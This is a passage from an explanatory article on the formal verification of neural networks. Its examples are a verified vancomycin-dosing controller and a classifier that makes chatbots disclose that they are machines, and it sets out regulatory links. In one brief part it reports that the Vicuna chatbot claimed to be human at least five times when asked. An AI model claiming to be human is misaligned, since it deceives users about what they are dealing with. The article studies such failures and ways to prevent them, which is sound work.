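The theorem has a gap at the start of treatment. It allows for drug already in the patient's blood when the network chooses the first dose, but its running total includes only the doses the network has given. In the example, a patient starts at 12 mg/L and receives 517 mg. Twelve hours later the true level in the model is 7.1 mg/L, but the theorem's total is only 3.5 mg/L because it omits what is left of the original 12 mg/L. Given a level of 3.5 mg/L, the network could choose up to 1,068 mg, which would raise the patient's level to about 22 mg/L.

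A device that measured the blood would get the correct figure of 7.1, so this is a flaw in the theorem more than a danger in the design. It is easy to repair because the vancomycin present at the start only declines, so the same induction works with the same $\psi$ if the running total includes it. The flaw doesn't affect patients who start with no vancomycin in the blood.

A less obvious problem is that a patient could leave the verified range of inputs by getting better. Marabou checked temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, but a healthy white cell count is often below 7,500. Sirman and colleagues require patients to be in this range at the start of treatment, and they argue that later changes do not matter because $\psi$ concerns only the drug. This is true only as long as the patient stays in the range. Widening the range and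 running Marabou again might fix the problem.

A more serious mismatch is that the model describes a swallowed drug, whereas doctors give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections outside the gut. Very little of it passes from the gut into the blood, so they give it by mouth mainly for infections of the gut itself. Payne, Buckingham and colleagues (2022), in *P17 Vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring*, looked at intravenous prescriptions when they reviewed how a British hospital trust treated active infections. If a nurse instead infused the "safe" 517 mg into a vein over one hour, the level would reach about 20.7 mg/L, slightly above the limit.

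The theorem also treats a patient's constants as fixed, although the kidneys clear vancomycin and the drug can damage the kidneys. *The Serum Concentration of Vancomycin as a Diagnostic Predictor*, a study of critically ill patients, points out that a high level can be a cause or a consequence of kidney injury. A perfect cap on the concentration would therefore probably not prevent all the kidney damage behind the 31.7% figure.

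A stricter specification would deal with both problems. An injected dose raises the concentration at once by $D/V$, after which it can only fall. So if the network never gives more than

$$V\,(C_{\text{safe}} - c) = 50 \times 8 = 400 \text{ mg}$$

the level stays within the limit however fast or slowly the kidneys work, even if their speed changes during treatment. The price is a maximum dose about a quarter lower. The rule still depends on the patient's volume and on the assumption that the drug mixes instantly. In reality it takes time to spread from the blood into other tissues, and more accurate models use several compartments.

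Both rules also assume an exact reading of the concentration, whereas the crosswind proof allowed for sensor error. If the reading could be too low by up to 1 mg/L, engineers could lower the limit used in $\psi$ from 20 to 19. Obtaining the readings would be a harder practical problem, since hospitals usually rely on occasional blood samples.

Finally, the limit applies to the peak concentration, while doctors mostly aim for a certain exposure over the day. They measure exposure as the area under the concentration curve over 24 hours, divided by the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from growing. The guidelines that Payne and colleagues describe recommend a ratio of 400 to 600, and *Therapeutic drug monitoring in patients treated with vancomycin* (Dogan, Kara and colleagues, 2025) gives 400 to 650. Limiting the peak also limits the exposure, because if the concentration never exceeds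 20 mg/L, the area over 24 hours is at most 24 × 20 = 480 mg·h/L.

But the theorem doesn't require the patient to get enough of the drug, so a network that gave almost none would satisfy it. Even the largest doses that the original $\psi$ allows could be too small. With the example's constants and a dose every 12 hours, these doses settle at about 800 mg and produce a daily exposure of about 320. For bacteria that stop growing at 1 mg/L, the recommended range starts at 400, which would require a limit of at least 25 mg/L. The choice of limit therefore affects whether the treatment works, and it is a medical decision that the proof cannot settle.

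### How good does the model have to be?

These problems illustrate the general objection that formally verifying an AI system proves something only about a mathematical model, which may not match reality. For example, no proof can show that a human body behaves like a well-mixed container.

Critics have aimed this objection mostly at much more ambitious plans. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. In the dosing case, the world model is the one-compartment model, the specification is the limit, and the verifier is Marabou together with Rocq. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he likes formal verification but that many papers substantially over-claim. Supporters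 have defended the proposal, for example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

For dosing, the best reply is that a model does not need to be accurate if its errors are on the safe side. The 400 mg rule works even when no one knows how fast the kidneys clear the drug. A device can also check the model during treatment. In the example, the model predicts a level of 7.1 mg/L before the second dose. If the kidneys were working at half the assumed speed, the level would be about 12.6 mg/L. The device could detect the difference, stop dosing and call a doctor.

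This reply is convincing for a drug in the bloodstream, because the process is fairly simple and hospitals can measure it. It is much weaker where nobody knows which simplifications are safe, such as in a model of how people will use a general-purpose AI system's advice. Even when the model is poor, a proof lets people inspect its assumptions. Anyone can read the definitions behind the dosing theorem and see that they assume a swallowed dose, fixed constants and no drug in the body at the start. A network with a good test record also depends on assumptions about its patients, but often nobody has written them down.

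### Checking the solver's work

Even with a perfect model, the theorem would depend on Marabou, whose answer Rocq accepts as an axiom. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Komendantskaya warns that solvers have bugs and rounding errors that attackers could exploit. She considers verifying a mature solver directly to be nearly infeasible, because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms.

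Her preferred solution comes from older kinds of solver. The solver records its reasoning in a proof certificate, and a much simpler program checks the certificate. If the solver has made a mistake, the check fails. A certificate is necessary only when the solver reports that a property holds, because anyone can confirm a reported failure by running the network on the input the solver found.

For Marabou, the certificates rely on the Farkas lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. It states that if a system has no solution, one can always prove this by multiplying the inequalities by suitable numbers and adding them up to get an impossible statement. Take

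$$x + y \le 3, \qquad x \ge 2, \qquad y \ge 2$$

Adding the last two gives $x + y \ge 4$. Combined with the first, this gives $4 \le 3$, so no $x$ and $y$ satisfy all three. Finding the right multipliers can be hard in a large system, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

The dosing network is not linear, but each of its neurons either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once the solver assumes one of these cases for enough neurons, the remaining problem is linear. Marabou's certificate is therefore a tree. Each branching point splits the problem into the two cases for a neuron, and each branch ends with the multipliers that prove it contains no counterexample. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that each one ends in a contradiction.

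The first checker for these certificates was an ordinary C++ program that rounded its calculations, so it raised the same question of trust. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024), which Komendantskaya co-wrote, presents a new checker written in Imandra, a theorem prover in which people can both run a program and prove it correct. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot hide an error. At first the researchers had certified only its core, but the later version, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025), comes with a full proof.

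Exact arithmetic is slower than the rounded arithmetic computers normally use, but this hardly matters for a dosing device because the check happens before treatment starts. The size of the certificates may be a bigger obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues report that certificates tend to be extremely large, which limits their use, and they are working on ways to shrink them.

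Vehicle does not yet use the checker. Daggitt and colleagues expect they can integrate it, but the dosing proof is in Rocq, so they would have to either build a similar checker there or trust a result from Imandra. A valid certificate would also show only that Marabou answered its query correctly, not that Vehicle had translated the specification correctly or that rounding in the program on the device would be harmless.

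Engineers could do without Marabou for this controller. The largest dose that $\psi$ allows is easy to compute from the current level and the patient's constants. If a line of conventional code capped the dose at that maximum, $\psi$ would hold for every network, and the Rocq proof, which provides most of the protection for the patient in this case study, would apply unchanged. Verifying the network would still show that the cap is never needed. Sirman and colleagues mention run-time filters of this general kind among related work but do not compare one with their method. A cap on each output would not be enough for a property such as robustness, which compares the network's outputs across many inputs.

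## The chatbot that must say it is a machine, and the link to regulation

The limit in the dosing proof was a number that the researchers could write down in one line, but somebody has to decide what a legal rule means before anyone can prove anything about it. The AISEC team calls its answer "policy-to-property" development on the project's web page, *AI Secure and Explainable by Construction*. Lawyers and security experts state a policy, and engineers turn it into a precise property and then build the system to satisfy it. The team planned one programming environment for all these people and chose self-driving cars and chatbots to try it on.

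The University of Southampton identifies this environment as Vehicle. Daggitt and colleagues had a working version by 2024, but it covers only the engineers' half of the plan. Its users must write logical formulas about a network's inputs and outputs, so a lawyer cannot enter a rule in it and would struggle to check that an engineer's formula captures the rule. Komendantskaya and her colleagues used a separate Python library called ANTONIO when they turned a legal rule into a verified property.

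### What the laws require

The rule required a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. In *ANTONIO*, Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) argue that to comply with such laws, a chatbot must recognise the question "Are you a robot?" with 100% accuracy. In *NLP Verification*, the group's longer study, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim but add "in theory". That study cites the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, and a Californian law of 2018. Komendantskaya co-wrote both papers.

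Article 50 of the final AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must learn this by their first interaction with the system at the latest. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement.

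The Californian law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law. A second Californian law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a reasonable person would take one for a human, its operator must clearly notify users that it is not. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours.

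None of these rules requires a chatbot to recognise a question. A notice at the start of every conversation would probably meet the European duty without any neural network, so the claim about 100% accuracy is wrong as a reading of the law. Recognising the question is still useful because people miss notices, and a chatbot that later insists it is human has deceived them even if it showed a notice at the start.

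### From a question to a region

David Gros, Yu Li and Zhou Yu published the R-U-A-Robot data set in 2021. It has 6,800 English sentences, of which 2,720 require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, 3,400 do not, and 680 are unclear. As a precaution, Casadio and colleagues counted the unclear ones as requiring disclosure. They also used a companion set of 2,917 queries, about half of them medical, so that a chatbot could recognise requests for medical advice and decline to answer.

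Their system uses a sentence encoder, a language model with 22 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to turn each sentence into a vector, which the researchers compress to 30 numbers. A small classifier with 128 hidden neurons then decides whether the sentence calls for disclosure. The proofs cover only this classifier, which has about 4,200 parameters. It would filter questions before they reach a chatbot and send those it recognises to a program with a fixed answer.

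After ordinary training, the classifier classified 93.6% of the test sentences correctly. One way to get guarantees beyond those sentences is to verify a small region around each sentence's vector, as is done for images. However, most points in such a region correspond to no sentence, whereas every point near an image is another image. The embedding gap is most severe here. A simple formula converts the water tank's centimetres to network inputs and back, but nobody can run a sentence encoder backwards to find out which sentences a region contains.

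Casadio and colleagues drew a cube around each of the 3,400 disclosure questions, extending 0.005 in each direction. Once the network had been suitably trained, a solver called ERAN verified 98% of the cubes. The researchers then generated 144,500 reworded questions, and fewer than 2% fell inside any cube. For the medical queries, ERAN verified 99.6% of the cubes, but the cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. The researchers call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

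Cubes ten times as wide contained 38% of the reworded robot questions, but ERAN could verify almost none of these cubes. In 30 dimensions, widening a cube tenfold multiplies its volume by $10^{30}$.

The gap also makes failed proofs harder to use. When Marabou finds an input that violates the property for the dosing controller, an engineer can read the patient's drug level from it. For the chatbot, Marabou finds a vector that may not correspond to anything a person could type.

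### Boxes made from reworded sentences

A better region is based on the ways people vary a question. ANTONIO misspells words, drops or reorders them, and can use a language model to rephrase whole sentences. The encoder turns the original and its variants into vectors, and ANTONIO draws the smallest box that contains them. With two coordinates instead of 30, the vectors (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.9) would give a box from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. The library rotates the data before drawing the boxes so that they fit more tightly.

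If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the box's limits in coordinate $j$, the specification is

$$N_{\text{disclose}}(x) > N_{\text{other}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } a_j \le x_j \le b_j,\ j = 1, \dots, 30$$

The classifier must give "disclose" the higher score at every point in the box. Training can also search this box for the point where the classifier does worst.

One comparison supports Komendantskaya's premise that data alone cannot make a model robust. For the ordinary classifier, Marabou verified 11.7% of the boxes built from changes to single words. Adding the reworded sentences to the training data raised test accuracy to 94.6%, but the share of verified boxes barely changed, at 11.3%. Training on the worst points in the boxes lowered accuracy slightly, to 92.4%, and raised the verified share to 45.1%.

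In their final experiment, Casadio and colleagues combined misspellings and word changes with rephrasings by Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023. They also tried a filter that discarded rewordings whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original's. The table shows the results, in per cent, with the 22-million-parameter encoder.

| Data and training | Disclosure or medical questions caught | Alarms that were correct | Boxes verified | Rewordings in verified boxes |
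|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary | 91.3 | 95.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Robot, on boxes | 98.6 | 85.0 | 15.9 | 19.0 |
| Robot, on filtered boxes | 98.9 | 85.1 | 21.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical, ordinary | 93.3 | 95.2 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Medical, on boxes | 97.4 | 93.4 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Medical, on filtered boxes | 97.2 | 93.1 | 73.5 | 70.6 |

Even the best classifier misses about one in 90 questions asking whether the chatbot is a robot, and Marabou could verify fewer than a quarter of its boxes. A classifier with a larger encoder caught 99.8% of the questions, but only 60% of the inputs it flagged were such questions. The filter is useful but falls well short of the standard the researchers set for it.

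The last column probably doesn't test new sentences. It is based on 15,530 medical rewordings, exactly the number that the researchers generated from the 989 queries they drew the boxes around. A box contains the sentences that define it, so the column mostly repeats the one before. It doesn't show how many of real users' questions would fall inside a verified box.

### When the box contains the wrong meaning

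A verified box may also contain sentences that mean something else. One of the robot boxes contained "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?". Casadio and colleagues found such errors in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes, or 0.09%, and in none of the medical ones. They seem to have counted errors only in the roughly 744 verified boxes, so the rate among those is closer to 0.4%. This is still low, and the mistake is fairly harmless, because the chatbot would say that it is a machine when nobody had asked.

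The rewordings that define the boxes are a bigger worry. The researchers asked two people to check 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the robot data. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label and the other judged that 24% didn't, and they often disagreed about which ones. The 0.09% figure excludes these rewordings because it counts only rewordings of original sentences that did not call for disclosure. So some boxes may be defined by sentences that no longer ask whether the speaker is a machine. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that a specification is more likely to be wrong here than in many other areas of verification.

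They also tried instructing Vicuna to identify itself when asked, without using a classifier. It caught only 58% of the questions and claimed to be human at least five times. That was a good argument for a separate filter at the time, but today's chatbots are far more capable, so a fair comparison would have to use one of them.

The filter also controls only how the chatbot responds to certain questions. If someone asks a chatbot about its favourite food and it describes its grandmother's cooking, it has misled them even though nobody asked whether it is a machine. Casadio and colleagues give the food question as an example where it is unclear whether the chatbot should disclose that it is a machine. They suggest that similar methods might also check a chatbot's answers, but they have not tried this.

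### What solvers can handle

The group turned its boxes into a benchmark called safeNLP for the annual competition between neural network solvers. It contains 1,080 queries from both data sets, each with a 20-second limit. All seven solvers in the 2025 results attempted it, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. All 13 solvers in 2026 also attempted it, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

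$\alpha\beta$-CROWN won overall in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the competition's regular track, which includes safeNLP. Even if all 209 unsettled queries came from safeNLP, it settled 871 of the 1,080 there, so its rate on safeNLP was at least 81%. But a solver earns the same points for finding an input that violates a property as for proving that the property holds, so a high score does not mean that the classifiers were safe.

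Vibecheck came second. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck and 94 for the fourth-placed solver, NeuralSAT, counting any results with missing counterexamples as incorrect. The organisers hope eventually to require solvers to supply proof certificates.

Networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest is an image classifier, and some of its 18 queries let only a single pixel change. Much smaller networks can be harder. The proposer of another benchmark trained six image classifiers specifically to be verifiable, then ran $\alpha\beta$-CROWN on them with up to 1,000 seconds per query. $\alpha\beta$-CROWN timed out on 5% of the queries overall and on 14% for one network.

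Transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, are even harder to verify. The designers of the competition's image transformers shrank them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. Casadio and colleagues note that even BERT, a small language model by current standards, has about 110 million parameters. They think solvers may never catch up with the growth of language models, so they verify a filter instead of the chatbot itself.

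### From a proof to a certificate

"Certifying" in the title of the 2024 study means proving, not certification by a regulator, which Komendantskaya's joint work on chatbots touches on only briefly. She and three colleagues wrote in their description of safeNLP that developers should provide "firm, and if possible, formal, guarantees" of accurate disclosure. The 2024 study puts the burden on the systems' designers instead of consumers. Neither text sets out what evidence a regulator should accept.

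Others on the project gave more specific legal advice. AISEC's *Engagement and Impact* page lists a 2022 response to the British government's consultation on the safety of self-driving vehicles. The response warned that laws on cybersecurity, data protection and vehicle safety put contradictory pressures on manufacturers, and it suggested "code as law" as a regulatory tool. The entry is unsigned, so these views cannot be attributed to Komendantskaya herself. The same page lists advice to the authorities in Dubai on traffic law for autonomous vehicles.

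Engineers could turn some current rules and standards into specifications more fully than others. Part of the European disclosure duty is easy to specify. "The notice appears before the first reply" is a precise property of conventional software, and engineers could verify it without analysing a language model. People must still judge whether the notice is clear, or whether it is obvious that a user is talking to a machine.

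The closest match to Komendantskaya's method is ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from 2023, covers the use of formal methods and deals with properties that resemble those in this group's papers. It does not set a universal pass mark, so someone still has to decide how large a change the network must withstand and whether verifying 22% of the boxes is enough.

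Aviation also offers some good candidates. In its guidance on machine learning, updated in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence. The agency had already studied them with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. One of Collins's benchmarks in the competition uses networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Its specifications are precise. They limit how far small input changes may move the estimate, require the estimate to move in the right direction when certain inputs change, and keep it within an expected range. Proving that a network meets them would not show whether the training data represent real flights.

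ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and is broader. Manufacturers following it derive safety requirements for the AI component and build an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. They could write some of those requirements, such as the crosswind car's limit on steering errors, as specifications, but not the acceptability of the risk or the claim that they had thought of every important hazard.

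Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the hardest to formalise. It requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Engineers can specify a speed limit or a maximum distance from the centre of a lane, but carefulness also covers how a driver approaches a school gate or gives way on a narrow road. The Act also defines travelling legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, whereas Komendantskaya and her colleagues called in their 2021 article for proof that cars obey the rules in all circumstances. Under the Act, a manufacturer could use a proof as evidence about one component, but would also need evidence of how the whole car compares with human drivers.
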